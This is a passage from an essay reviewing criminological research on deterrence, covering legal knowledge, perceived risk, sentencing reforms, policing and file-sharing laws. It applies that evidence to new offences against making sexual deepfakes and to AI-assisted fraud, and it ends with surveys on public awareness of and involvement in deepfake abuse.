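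People are also often wrong about laws that govern their own jobs. *Do People Know the Law?* (Van Rooij, 2021) reviewed research on employment, family life, crime, schools and health care, and found that ignorance and misunderstanding of the law were common among both lay people and professionals. Some of the studies it reviewed tested doctors on the law about withholding treatment, and teachers and head teachers on school law. Another, *Norms, learning, and law* (Kim, 1999), surveyed workers in Missouri, New York and California. Workers in all three states tended to believe that an employer needed a good reason to dismiss them, but employers could dismiss them at will.

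Although the workers in Kim's study had a great deal at stake, they assumed that the law matched their own sense of fairness, much like the respondents whom Darley and colleagues tested on unusual criminal rules. The errors among professionals matter because McGlynn and Toparlak hope that teachers will cite the deepfake offence to pupils, and teachers can't do so reliably if they are unsure of the law themselves.

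Van Rooij does not conclude that better knowledge would produce obedience, and questions the whole idea of a straight line from rule to behaviour.

### Guessing the odds

The maximum penalty for a crime is easier to know than the chance of receiving it. In late 2009, Piquero and colleagues surveyed 420 American adults by telephone and asked them the probability of being arrested while driving under the influence of alcohol. The average answer was 35%, and half said 25% or more. The actual probability is about 0.5%, according to research on arrests. Only 17 people (4%) guessed 1% or lower. Unusually many answered 50%, which Piquero and colleagues take as a sign that many people had little idea of the probability.

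They also asked how long a convicted offender would serve for nine crimes and compared the answers with federal sentences. The typical guess was accurate for the most notorious crimes. The median guess for murder was 240 months, compared with an actual median of 235, and for arson both were 60. Guesses were much less accurate for less visible crimes. People guessed 48 months for fraud, where the federal median was 10, and 12 months for simple drug possession, where it was zero. The comparison is rough because American states handle most ordinary crime, and their sentences differ from federal ones.

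Overestimates of this kind should help deterrence, but people may not overestimate the risk for deepfakes in the same way. Drivers see police cars and roadside checks and have heard decades of warnings about drink-driving. Someone using a nudify site at home sees no such signs of enforcement and might guess that the chance of being caught is close to zero.

Stricter enforcement can deter more crime only if it raises people's estimates of how certain, severe or swift punishment is. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) tested whether this happens in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*. Interviewers telephoned 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties and asked how certain, severe or swift punishment was in their county for homicide, robbery, aggravated assault and burglary. The researchers then compared the answers with court and police data for the same counties over the preceding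 ten years.

Residents of counties that punished crime more mostly did not report more punishment, which suggests that people generally do not notice local enforcement. Of twenty estimates of the link between actual and perceived punishment, two were positive and statistically significant, one was negative and significant, and seventeen were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in twenty. People who had committed crimes perceived punishment levels no more accurately than people who had not. Respondents also greatly underestimated the share of convicted criminals who go to jail or prison, so the public does not exaggerate every part of the risk.

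*Arrested Development* reports that none of several studies comparing real with perceived risk found evidence that the two were related. One of those studies, by Lochner, at first found that young people in counties with higher arrest rates for car theft gave higher estimates of the risk, but the link disappeared once Lochner adjusted for age, income and similar factors. People do seem to know which crimes are riskier than others. Erickson and Gibbs asked Arizona residents about ten offences and found a modest match between the residents' ranking and the real arrest rates.

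Scholars disagree about how much this matters. According to *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research*, some see the mismatch as a challenge to deterrence theory, while others consider it misleading and uninformative. There is a good case for the second view of Kleck's design. Residents have little reason to know how their county's burglary convictions compare with those of a county 500 miles away, and a burglar probably pays more attention to a nearby patrol car. Long-standing differences between places also reveal little about whether people notice a sudden, well-publicised change. Studies of new laws and police crackdowns can address that question more directly.

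The criminologist Robert Apel reads the same literature more favourably. In *Sanctions, Perceptions, and Crime* (2022), he concludes that people are generally, if imperfectly, aware of the punishments the law allows, and that they notice changes in enforcement, especially of behaviour that concerns them personally. According to the handbook chapter *Deterrence Perceptions* (2021), the average citizen is poor at estimating how likely and how severe punishments are, but young people and offenders are more accurate about common offences such as drinking and marijuana use.

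The marijuana users in the household survey fit Apel's reading well, but other groups don't. In the survey by Piquero and colleagues, people who admitted to driving after drinking too much guessed the arrest risk no more accurately than anyone else. A rule can also seem personally relevant only to people who know it exists, as marijuana smokers do with drug law. Apel's reading therefore seems likely to hold for people who sell nudify tools or commit fraud with cloned voices, and much less likely to hold for a boy who thinks of a fake nude as a prank.

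### Do people who expect punishment offend less?

If a survey finds that people who shoplift think the risk of arrest is low, the low estimate may have led them to steal, or they may have lowered their estimate after stealing without being caught. Most early surveys could not separate these explanations, because interviewers asked about present beliefs and past crimes in the same sitting.

A panel survey deals with part of the problem by questioning the same people more than once. In *The Deterrent Effect of Perceived Severity*, Paternoster and Iovanni (1986) gave questionnaires to tenth-grade pupils, most of them about 15 or 16, at nine high schools in a south-eastern American city in autumn 1981, and again a year later. Complete answers came from 1,173 pupils. The questions covered four offences: stealing something worth less than 10 dollars, vandalism, under-age drinking and using marijuana.

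The researchers measured perceived certainty by asking pupils how likely the police were to catch them, with five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". They measured perceived severity by asking pupils to suppose that the police had caught them and a court had punished them, and to rate how much of a problem the punishment would cause in their lives. In the second year, the pupils reported how often they had committed each offence since the first questionnaire, so the researchers could compare the pupils' beliefs with their later behaviour.

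The wording of the severity question came from Grasmick and Bryjak, who had used it with adults and reported a fairly strong link between expecting severe punishment and offending less. They had compared people's present beliefs with crimes committed at any time in the past. Paternoster and Iovanni got nearly the same result when they compared beliefs with past offending in their own data, but the link was about 30% weaker when they used later offending. Part of the earlier link probably arose because people who had offended without being punished came to expect less severe punishment.

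The table shows how several of the pupils' first-year answers related to their offending over the following year. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and a negative one means that pupils who scored higher offended less. The last column gives the standardized effect of each answer after controlling for all the others.

| First-year answer | Correlation with later offending | Effect after allowing for the others |
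|---|---|---|
| Friends' offending | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Moral beliefs | −0.43 | −0.17 |
| Parents' supervision | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Social sanctions (disapproval from other people) | −0.38 | −0.09 |
| Perceived certainty | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| Perceived severity | −0.19 | 0.02 |

On their own, certainty and severity both predicted less offending, and certainty predicted it better. Neither had a detectable effect once the analysis included friends, parents, moral beliefs and informal sanctions. A correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the differences in offending between pupils. Tyler cites a similar figure from drug research, where people's estimates of the risk explained about 5% of the differences in use.

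Other surveys also found little evidence that perceived severity deters. Grasmick and Bryjak counted twelve earlier studies of it, and only two found that people who expected harsher punishment offended less, whereas most studies of certainty found a moderate effect. That certainty matters more than severity is therefore one of the more consistent results in this research. Surveys may exaggerate the difference, however, because when everyone fears a penalty about equally, differences in fear can't explain who offends. The pupils' severity scores seem to have bunched near the top of the scale, which suggests that nearly all of them thought punishment would be a big problem.

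In Becker's formula, a harsh penalty matters most to people who expect the police to catch them. Grasmick and Bryjak found this pattern, but Paternoster and Iovanni found that the link between severity and later offending was weakest among the pupils who thought arrest most likely. VoxEU's *Subjective beliefs, deterrence, and the propensity to drive while intoxicated* is closer to the formula, concluding that harsher penalties do not deter drivers who see little risk of receiving them. The pupils' answers are a reason to treat the formula as a rough guide to the beliefs that matter, and to be cautious about how it combines them.

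### Fear of the law and fear of other people

Paternoster and Iovanni argue that the severity question never measured fear of punishment alone. A pupil who says that a conviction would be "a very big problem" may be thinking about the fine, or about their parents. In British research they cite, 68% of young people said the most important consequence of arrest would be trouble with family or friends, 22% said the risk of losing a job, and 10% said the punishment itself. Among the American pupils, the correlation between perceived severity and later offending shrank from −0.19 to −0.05 once the analysis controlled for the expected reactions of other people and the effect on the pupils' education.

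The effects of law and shame are hard to separate, because an arrest is often how parents and schools find out. If a pupil avoids vandalism because an arrest would mean facing a furious father, the law has contributed to that decision, yet the analysis counts it as an effect of the father's anger. Paternoster and Iovanni accept this, and add that legal penalties may strengthen moral beliefs over the long run. They found only that the fear of legal punishment had no direct and immediate effect on minor offences, which does not rule out indirect or long-term effects.

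The indirect route may be stronger for sexual deepfakes, because a police call to the family home could frighten a sixteen-year-old far more than the likely sentence. Friends restrain pupils less dependably, since their behaviour was the best predictor in the survey and can push a pupil towards offending.

Tyler's review compares deterrence with legitimacy, the belief that an authority has the right to make rules and that people should obey them. In studies that measure both, legitimacy has more influence on whether people keep the law. Legitimacy depends largely on whether people think the police and courts treat them fairly. That gives police some reason to be careful with first-time teenage offenders, whatever punishment they deserve.

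### People the surveys miss

Pupils answered the panel survey again a year later, but people's estimates of risk can shift within six months. What a pupil believed in autumn 1981 may have changed by the time that pupil was in a shop the following summer. If so, the survey understates the influence of beliefs at the moment of the offence. It also can't rule out that another trait, such as caution, made pupils both expect arrest and behave well.

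Some researchers instead ask people whether they would commit a crime in future or in an imagined situation, which measures the belief and the decision at the same time. But Paternoster and Iovanni warn that nobody knows how well these answers match what people go on to do. People also answer questionnaires when they are calm, but Apel finds that the links from circumstances to perceived risk, and from perceived risk to behaviour, can weaken in emotionally or socially charged situations.

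The samples include few of the people the law most needs to reach. Piquero and colleagues interviewed adults through household telephone lines. Their respondents were 52 years old on average, about one in eight admitted to recent drink-driving, and only a third of the people they tried to interview took part. Paternoster and Iovanni surveyed pupils who were in class that day, which left out truants and those who had left school. They also note that nearly all such research concerns trivial offences, and suspect that the threat of punishment may do more to deter planned crimes such as burglary for theft or drug trafficking. Large-scale fraud with AI tools seems to belong among the planned crimes.

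Figures for the general population can therefore mislead in either direction. In a 1973 book that Piquero and colleagues draw on, Zimring and Hawkins observed that if only 10% of people know the penalty for a crime, that 10% might include almost everyone who needs to be deterred.

Interviewing offenders doesn't fully solve this problem. MacCoun and colleagues mention a survey of prison and jail inmates, most of whom had thought at the time of the offence that the police were unlikely to catch them. Deterrence theory would predict this of people who went ahead with a crime. But the survey left out people who considered the same crimes and gave up the idea because they thought the police would catch them.

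## Studies of changes in sentencing, penalties and policing

Surveys miss people who considered a crime and dropped the idea, but researchers can detect them indirectly through crime records. If a legislature raises a penalty on a known date, and offending then falls more among the people the change affects than among others, the change probably deterred some would-be offenders. Researchers have studied many such changes for theft, violence, speeding and illegal downloading. Longer sentences have mostly reduced offending less than a higher chance of being caught has.

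### A French law with a misleading word

In August 2007, France introduced minimum sentences for recidivists, as Nicolas Sarkozy had promised during that year's presidential campaign. The minimum was one year for an offence with a three-year maximum and four years for an offence with a ten-year maximum. The sentence could include suspended prison time and probation, and judges could go below the minimum if they gave reasons.

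"Recidivist" means one thing in conversation and another in the French penal code, and Philippe (2024), in *Learning by Offending*, used the difference to test what offenders knew. In everyday speech, a recidivist is anyone with a criminal record who commits another crime. In law, it is someone who commits the same or a related offence again, usually within five years. The code treats all thefts as related, and all drug offences. A burglar with a past conviction for shoplifting is therefore a recidivist, but a burglar with a past conviction for drug use is only a "repeat offender" in Philippe's terms, and the new minimums did not apply. In 2006, 39% of the people whom French courts convicted already had a record, but only 7.5% were recidivists in the legal sense, according to Ouss and Philippe (2024), in *Are mandatory minimum sentences an effective tool to prevent recidivism?*

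Philippe counted 95 reports on the law in two national newspapers and two evening television bulletins between June and September 2007. Only six defined the term clearly. The justice minister gave interviews to all four outlets but never mentioned the distinction.

Philippe could therefore infer what offenders believed from which crimes they committed. People who understood the law would commit fewer crimes of a kind they had committed before, but would commit other kinds as often as usual. People who knew only the everyday meaning would think the law covered anyone with a record, so crime would fall among both recidivists and repeat offenders. People who had not heard of the law would not change their behavior.

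The courts applied the law. Recidivists received 3.5 more months in prison on average, a 67% increase, and about four more months of probation. Sentences for first-time offenders and other repeat offenders barely changed.

To see whether crime responded, Philippe used difference-in-differences. He compared the change among recidivists, who were affected, with the change over the same period among first-time and repeat offenders in the same 177 courts, who were not. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the groups equally, such as the summer holidays.

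Recidivists committed no fewer crimes in the three or six months after the law took effect. The three-month estimate was an increase of less than 1% of the average. Repeat offenders did not cut back either, so even the misunderstood version of the law seems to have deterred nobody. This method would miss a deterrent effect that was equal across all three groups, but the total number of crimes in each group also stayed flat.

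### Learning the law in court

Offenders might have ignored the law because they had not heard of it, or because they knew about the longer sentences and did not care. To find out which, Philippe followed 33,340 people who had committed an offence within three months before or after the law took effect. Recidivists who offended just after it took effect received the harsher sentences, and the judge had to refer to the new law in the verdict. Those who offended just before were sentenced under the old rules. Philippe then counted each person's crimes in the four years after their trial or release. Everyone faced the same penalties by then, so a difference between the groups would reflect what they had been through in court.

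Recidivists sentenced under the new law each later committed about 0.15 fewer of the crimes it targeted, compared with an average of 1.32. Philippe's working paper, *Learning by doing*, reports a fall of 8% in its introduction and about 12% in its main results, while Ouss and Philippe report 11%. Other crimes showed no significant change. The effect was strongest early on, at 17% over the first year after release and 9.5% over the first three years.

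These offenders cut back only on crimes that would bring a minimum sentence, including crimes that resembled much older convictions. A longer stay in prison would probably have reduced their other crimes too. Philippe also compared people who had come into contact with the law in different ways.

| Group | Received a harsher sentence | In court for the verdict | Later crimes of the targeted kind | Other later crimes |
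|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivists who attended their trial | Yes | Yes | Fell by about 10% | No significant change |
| Recidivists who missed their trial | Yes | No | No significant change | No significant change |
| Co-defendants of recidivists | No | Yes | Fell | No significant change |
| Recidivists' former partners in crime | No | No | No significant change | No significant change |
| First-time offenders tried in the same session for other cases | No | Yes | No significant change | No significant change |

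About a fifth of defendants missed their trial, so they served the longer sentences without hearing the judge. They showed no particular shift away from the targeted crimes, but Philippe cautions that absentees differ from other defendants in ways that might explain this. The evidence from co-defendants is stronger, because they learned the rule by watching a partner be sentenced, without receiving a longer sentence themselves. Strangers in the same courtroom showed no detectable learning, although French courts often read out all the verdicts together at the end of a session.

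Philippe left out minors, which limits the study's relevance to teenagers who use nudify apps. The study also counted only crimes that ended in conviction. An offender who had merely become better at avoiding the police would therefore look reformed, although that skill should also have reduced convictions for other crimes.

Philippe estimates that the extra prison time under the French law cost about 10,000 euros per offender and prevented about 0.21 crimes, including crimes that co-defendants would otherwise have committed. The law would have paid for itself only if each prevented crime would have cost society more than 40,000 euros. In British government estimates, only homicide and rape cost that much, and the study did not cover them.

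### A new offence with few convictions

The French offenders already knew that theft and assault were crimes, and the reform changed only the penalty. News of a deepfake offence changes q, the belief that the act is a crime, which mattered more than doubling the sentence in the earlier worked example. "Making a fake nude is now illegal" is also much easier to repeat accurately than the French definition of a recidivist. The failure of publicity in France is therefore weaker evidence against publicising a new offence than it first appears. It is more relevant to details such as whether the law covers making an image or only sharing it, which reporters are likely to leave out, as French reporters left out the definition.

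Learning the law through the courts looks much less promising. French courts sentenced thousands of recidivists within a few months of the reform, yet knowledge of the law barely spread beyond the people involved in each case. Where courts have convicted almost nobody, there are very few cases to learn from. Someone making a fake nude for the first time has usually not been through a trial where they could learn the rule, and a trial afterwards comes too late to protect the victim.

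The French co-defendants changed their behaviour without any extra punishment, which suggests a way to use the first few cases. When police or a school deal with one boy for making a fake, several others in the same group chat may have asked for it or passed it on. Explaining the law to all of them while they are paying attention would resemble what happened to the co-defendants, but whether sixteen-year-olds would respond in the same way is a guess.

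The French results apply more directly to AI-assisted fraud, because the penal code groups fraud with theft and fraudsters know that fraud is illegal. A legislature that raised the maximum sentence for fraud with a cloned voice would change only the severity of the punishment, as France did, and could expect little deterrence from the announcement.

Some tougher sentences seem to have deterred people in the short run. Ouss and Philippe point to the American "three strikes" laws, which can bring more than 20 years in prison for a third offence, and suggest that these had a measurable effect partly because they were well known. That is plausible, but those laws were also far harsher than the French one. Third offences also became more violent, though there were fewer of them. Knowing that punishment is harsher does not always deter people, either. American research that Philippe cites found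 that young people realise that punishment gets harsher when they become adults, although they underestimate by how much, and that their self-reported offending does not fall.

### Police patrols in high-crime places

Crime clusters in small places, such as a few street corners or a block of flats. Police forces have responded with hot spots policing, which concentrates patrols and other work there. Researchers have compared these places with similar ones that received ordinary policing.

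| Review | Type of policing and crime | Studies | Average fall in crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchan and Braga (2024) | Hot spots, violent crime | 32 | 24% |
| Braga and Weisburd (2020) | Hot spots, all crime | 53 | 16% |
| Weisburd and colleagues (2024) | Extra patrols over large areas, all crime | 17 | 9% or 6%, depending on the method |

The 24% figure comes from the more recent of the two reviews behind *Hot spots policing*, a guide that the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, updated in September 2026. The 16% figure comes from Braga and Weisburd (2020), *Does Hot Spots Policing Have Meaningful Impacts on Crime?* Braga and Weisburd also analysed the same 53 studies with the measure used in earlier reviews, which does not suit counts of crimes, and found a fall of only about 8%. Their preferred measure is a ratio. If crimes fall from 100 to 80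 where police concentrate and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the ratio is 80 to 95, a relative fall of 16%.

Patrols reduce crime less when police spread them thinly. Weisburd, Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Can increasing preventive patrol in large geographic areas reduce crime?*, found smaller falls in crime when police increased patrols across whole districts or cities, and only one estimate, a 9% fall, was statistically significant. They recommend sending patrols to specific places at specific times.

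Randomised trials also find smaller effects than weaker designs do, so the true average may be below these figures. It is still much larger than any effect the French law had in its first months.

It's less clear that hot spots policing reduces crime by making people fear arrest. The College of Policing notes that the reviews did not test how it works, and an officer on a corner can also interrupt a fight or make a theft impractical. Police who tried to fix the conditions behind a problem reduced violent crime at hot spots by 35%, compared with 16% for traditional enforcement. *Disorder policing to reduce crime* (Braga, 2024), a review of 56 studies, likewise found the strongest effects from problem-solving.

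One British trial suggests that police visibility matters even without the threat of arrest. Police community support officers, who have no general power of arrest, spent 21 more minutes patrolling hot spots in Peterborough. Each hot spot then had less crime, and the difference was equivalent to 85 to 360 days of imprisonment.

AI misuse also has hot spots, since a few websites and chat channels serve many users. To have the effect of a street patrol, police would need to be visible on those sites, for example through a message shown to every visitor.

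The street evidence is least reliable for predicting whether AI misuse will be displaced, meaning that it moves elsewhere instead of stopping. Crime mostly did not move around the corner from hot spots, and some reviews found that nearby streets became slightly safer. But a street robber who avoids one corner has to find another with suitable victims and a way out, while a person who finds one nudify site closed or watched can find another with a single search. The success of problem-solving probably carries over better, because removing adverts and search listings makes the tools harder to reach.

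### Speeding tickets

Speeding is closer to AI misuse in that ordinary people do it often and usually get away with it. Philippe cites research by the economists Libor Dušek and Christian Traxler, who used camera records for more than a million cars to compare Czech drivers going just above the speed that triggered a ticket with otherwise very similar drivers going just below it. Getting a ticket cut later speeding by about a third, and higher fines added little to this effect. Two years later, drivers had not gone back to their old habits.

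The drivers already knew the speed limit, so what they learned from the ticket was that the camera worked, which raised p, their perceived chance of being caught. The effect probably lasted because the cameras were still there. In the drunk-driving crackdown in Tyler's review, the effect wore off once drivers noticed that the real risk of being caught was still low.

A speed camera checks every passing car and can link it to an owner, but nothing checks every image that people make with software on their own computers. A chatbot that requires an account does receive each request, and could respond to an attempt to undress someone in a photograph by immediately issuing a warning or suspending the account. That would be as prompt and predictable as a speeding ticket, though a company would impose the penalty. It would also reach only people who had already tried, and some of them would switch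 to software that keeps no records.

### Laws against file-sharing

Illegal downloading is the closest precedent for the deepfake offences. Many otherwise law-abiding people did it at home, often saw little wrong with it, and had good reason to think nobody was watching.

On 1 April 2009, a new Swedish law made file-sharers easier to identify. It allowed copyright holders to ask a court to make an internet provider name the customer behind an IP address, the number that identifies a connection. Most file-sharers were at risk because BitTorrent, the most popular system, makes people upload a file to others while they download it.

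Adermon and Liang (2010) report in *Piracy, Music and Movies* that Swedish internet traffic fell by 40% overnight when a copyright enforcement law took effect. The published version, *Piracy and music sales* (2014), compared Sweden with Norway and Finland and estimated that the law cut traffic by 16% over the first six months and raised music sales by 36%. After six months, the effects had almost completely disappeared.

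Adermon and Liang think weak enforcement was the likely reason. By late 2010, copyright holders had filed only a few requests for customers' identities, all under appeal, and no court had convicted anyone under the law. Three providers had announced that they would destroy the records linking customers to addresses. Over the next few years, the courts dealt with only a handful of file-sharers, while hundreds of thousands of people took steps to get round the law, according to TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014).

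The traffic figures can't show whether people lost their fear or learned to hide their downloads, because a disguised download uses as much capacity as an open one. This matters for policy because a few well-publicised convictions might frighten people who had lost their fear, but would mostly encourage those already hiding to hide better.

The trial of four operators of The Pirate Bay, then the largest BitTorrent site, also complicates the Swedish result. It began in February 2009, and a court found them guilty on 17 April, less than three weeks after the law took effect. Some of the early fall may therefore reflect the trial. But the verdict did not keep users away for long, perhaps because they took it as a sign that the authorities were after the people running the sites. American file-sharers seem to have reasoned similarly. Studies that Adermon and Liang cite found that piracy fell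 in 2003 when the record industry announced that it would sue file-sharers, and rose again when it said that it would sue only major offenders.

Japan changed its law on downloading pirated music and video in two steps, which allows a rough comparison between making an act unlawful and adding a criminal penalty. Knowingly downloading these files became unlawful in January 2010 but carried no criminal punishment. From October 2012, downloaders faced up to two years in prison or a fine of 2 million yen (about $25,500 at the time), as Fitzpatrick (2012) reported in *Law comes to one of the Internet's Wild Wests*.

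A broadband traffic report by the Japanese internet provider IIJ (2013) examined its own customers' traffic. Traffic fell in January 2010, which IIJ attributed to the change in the law. The long-term trend also changed, and file sharing apparently made up a shrinking share of the total. After October 2012, traffic fluctuated for a while, but the trend stayed the same. The worked example gave a similar result, but IIJ's data cover only one company, with no comparison country, and the people easiest to deter may already have stopped in 2010.

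Another measure makes the 2012 penalty look more effective. The number of computers on Winny and Share, two Japanese file-sharing networks, fell by 40% in the year after the penalty took effect, according to an industry body quoted by First (2013) in *1 Year After Japan's Stricter Download Law, Music Sales Stagnate*. Phro's *Still no arrests one year after illegal downloading law went into effect* reports that police arrested no one for downloading during that year, so at first sight the threat worked without being carried out.

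But in February 2013 the police had arrested 27 file-sharers in a three-day operation, according to The Gipster's blog post *Japanese Police Arrest 27 File-Sharers in Nationwide Show of Force* (2013). The police presumably used the older, harsher law against uploading, but the arrests would have given users of Winny and Share reason to worry whichever law applied. Both networks were also old by then, and some of their users may have moved to streaming sites or foreign networks, so displacement could account for a good deal of the 40%.

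The English creation offence took effect on 6 February 2026. If it followed the Swedish pattern, any fall in deepfake-making that began then would mostly have disappeared by August, unless convictions had followed. A study covering only the first three months would show the fall but not its reversal.

The Swedish case may even overstate how well the law would deter people from making images they keep to themselves. BitTorrent users reveal their IP addresses to everyone sharing the same file, and record companies had the money and motive to collect them. Someone who uses a nudify site reveals an address only to the site, so police would have to obtain the site's records to identify its users.

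Sharing a fake among people who know each other is hardly anonymous. If a pupil sends one to a class group chat, any of thirty classmates can show it to a teacher. That pupil is much easier to identify than a Swedish file-sharer, so whether the threat of punishment lasts depends mainly on whether the school and the police act once somebody reports the fake.

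## Surveys and interviews about the law on deepfakes

A pupil who thinks of a fake nude as a joke has no reason to fear the police until somebody mentions the law. Surveys could show how many people are in that position, but pollsters' questions have measured different things. Someone may be unsure whether making a sexual deepfake is a crime, which in the worked example's terms means a middling q, or may believe that it is legal, which means a q near zero. Someone who thinks it ought to be legal could have any q, since people can know that an act is illegal and still want it to be legal, as many do with marijuana.

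### What the public knows

The lowest figure comes from a survey in England and Wales, where 14% of 1,700 people aged 16 and over were aware of the current legislation on deepfakes. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey, which the consultancy Crest Advisory ran in April 2025 for the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser.

In April 2025 it was already a crime to share a sexual deepfake or threaten to share one, but Parliament did not pass the offence of creating one until June. The 14% therefore can't show how many people know that making one is now illegal. *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes*, on the police website Science & Technology in Policing, nevertheless sets the figure beside the creation offence, as if the public had overlooked it. The page also gives the maximum sentence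 for creating a deepfake as two years, but it is six months.

Asking about "legislation" probably also makes people look more ignorant of the law than they are. Someone who has never heard of the Online Safety Act may still guess correctly that sharing a fake nude of a colleague is a crime. They would truthfully say they were unaware of the legislation, but they know enough about the law to be deterred by it.

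People did better when asked whether a particular act was legal. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *A call to end AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2024) reports that 40% of UK adults surveyed either thought AI-generated sexual images of under-18s were legal or did not know. The other 60% presumably answered correctly. The subject must account for part of the difference from Crest's 14%, because most people know that sexual images of children are illegal in general.

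The foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, published "did not know" and "thought it was legal" as a single figure. Separate figures would be more useful for policy, because one reminder might make an unsure person hesitate, but someone confident that the images are legal would first have to be convinced otherwise. The charity also runs a helpline, Stop It Now, whose callers include people who view AI-generated abuse images. Asking those callers the same question would show whether people at risk of offending know the law better than the public does, as marijuana users did.

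In the same survey, 88% said that such images should be illegal. Even if the other 12% were all among the 40% who did not know the images were already illegal, at least 28% of adults wanted a ban without knowing that one existed. This is surprising because Darley and colleagues found that people tend to assume the law matches their own moral opinions. Perhaps people expect the law to lag behind new technology. Seven in ten had not known that anyone was using AI to make sexual images of under-18s, so many were answering a legal question about something they had only just heard of.

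Comments in a larger survey support the same conclusion. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023 and invited comments on deepfakes. Many wrote that they did not know whether their country had any penalties. More than half of the South Koreans who commented demanded stronger laws, although South Korea already prohibited non-consensual intimate deepfakes. Some may have thought the existing law was too weak, while others may not have known about it. The proportions are rough because the two researchers who sorted the comments into themes agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

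If people do expect the law to be out of date, moral intuition is an even less reliable guide to the deepfake offences than to older crimes. Someone may think that making a fake nude is wrong and still assume that it is legal. Such people are probably the easiest to reach, since a campaign would only have to tell them that it is illegal, which they would welcome.

### What the public approves of

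In the Crest survey's headline result, about a quarter of respondents either thought it legally and morally acceptable to view, share, make or sell a sexual deepfake without the consent of the person shown, or were neutral. Turner's *One in Four See No Issue with Sexual Deepfakes, Police Survey Finds* describes one of the survey's scenarios, in which a person makes an intimate deepfake of their partner, tells the partner about it, and shares it with other people after an argument. Of the respondents, 13% said that this should be both legally and morally acceptable, and 9% felt neutral.

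Respondents were asked what the law ought to be, so their answers don't show whether they knew the current law. Someone who chose "acceptable" may have known that sharing the image was already a crime, and someone who wanted it banned may have thought there was no law against it. About two in five of the headline quarter in Turner's example were neutral rather than approving. The NPCC mentioned the neutral answers in its press release, but Paul, reporting for the radio station LBC, began by saying that one in four people think there is nothing wrong with sharing such images.

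Respondents who found sexual deepfakes acceptable were more likely to be men under 45, to watch pornography and to hold views that Crest classed as aligned with misogyny. Roughly the same groups are the most likely to make sexual deepfakes. Crest also asked about awareness of the law, so comparing each person's answers would show whether those who find sexual deepfakes acceptable are also the least likely to know the law.

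In the Crest survey, 92% of respondents said the images are harmful, though most rated other crimes, such as having a phone stolen, as more harmful. Umbach and colleagues asked their respondents to rate whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). Secretly filming or photographing a real person scored 0.56 higher on average than making a deepfake of an ordinary person, and sharing a deepfake scored 0.68 higher than viewing one. Men gave lower ratings than women for every act involving deepfakes.

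If people guess the law from ratings like these, they will be surest that sharing is illegal and less sure about making. The English creation offence is more vulnerable to this misunderstanding than to any other. But the ratings are averages, and they depend on the circumstances. In *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave people short scenarios and examined how their judgments varied with who was in the image, how that person was related to others in the scenario, and what happened to the image.

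Crest calls its sample nationally representative by gender, age, ethnicity and region, but in a submission to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, it wrote that the study's design made it inappropriate to generalise the results to the wider population. The 14% and the 25% therefore suggest that ignorance and tolerance are common, but the exact numbers deserve little weight. The surveys also leave out the youngest offenders, such as a fourteen-year-old who makes fakes of classmates, because Crest interviewed nobody under 16 and the others interviewed only adults.

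### How many people admit to it

The most recent large survey of offending is reported in *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2026). According to *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026), it covered 7,231 adults, about 2,400 each in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers asked how often, since turning 18, they had made, shared or threatened to share a fake sexual image of another adult without permission. Of those surveyed, 3.2% said they had done at least one of these with an AI-made image, and another 1.4% with an image altered without AI.

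The rate was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. A plain average of these would be about 4.1%, so the overall figure of 3.2% must weight each country by its population, and it mostly describes Americans. It understates the British rate by nearly half.

Other surveys give very different figures, largely because they count different things. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study of 6,109 people that included images altered by any digital means. In the Crest survey, 79 people had made a deepfake of any kind, and about 27 of them had made a sexual one of somebody they knew.

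| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share who had done it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier study cited by Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 people in Australia, New Zealand and the UK | Making, sharing or threatening to share, with any digital tool | About 8% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2026 | 7,231 adults in Australia, the UK and the US | Making, sharing or threatening to share, with AI | 3.2% |
| Umbach and colleagues, 2024 | 16,693 adults in ten countries | Making, sharing or threatening to share a deepfake video | 1.8% |
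| Crest | 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales | Making a sexual deepfake of someone they knew, possibly with consent | About 1.6% |

Figures this small are easily skewed. People who have committed an offence may not admit it, which lowers the total, and a few respondents who answer without reading the questions can raise it considerably. The difference between 1.8% and 3.2% is not evidence of growth, because the earlier survey counted only videos and left out the still images that most nudify tools produce.

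Crest also asked people what they might do in the future, which crime surveys seldom do. Of those who had never made a deepfake, 182 said they would, and 51 of them (3% of the whole sample) wanted to make a sexual or intimate one of somebody they knew. Some may have had a consenting partner in mind, but these 51 are the closest match in any of these surveys to the people a new offence is supposed to deter, because they have thought of making such a deepfake and have not yet done it.

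### Motives

People in the three-country survey who had made images most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Those who had shared images most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Some wanted to destroy the target's reputation (22% of makers and 26% of sharers) or did it for money (12% of makers and 20% of sharers). The most common targets were current or former sexual partners.

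Among people who had shared images, 56% had shared images of men and 41% had shared images of women. By contrast, nearly all the material on deepfake websites shows women. Interviews by Flynn and colleagues suggest one reason for the difference. Some deepfakes of men are jokes that circulate among friends and seldom reach pornography sites. In June 2024 the researchers interviewed ten Australians who had made and shared sexual deepfakes, and fifteen victims. Luca (the study uses pseudonyms) had made images of male friends in sexual scenes with other men for bucks' parties (stag nights), and had some printed on T-shirts. Idris had made images of a male friend whom others were teasing for "acting a bit gay".

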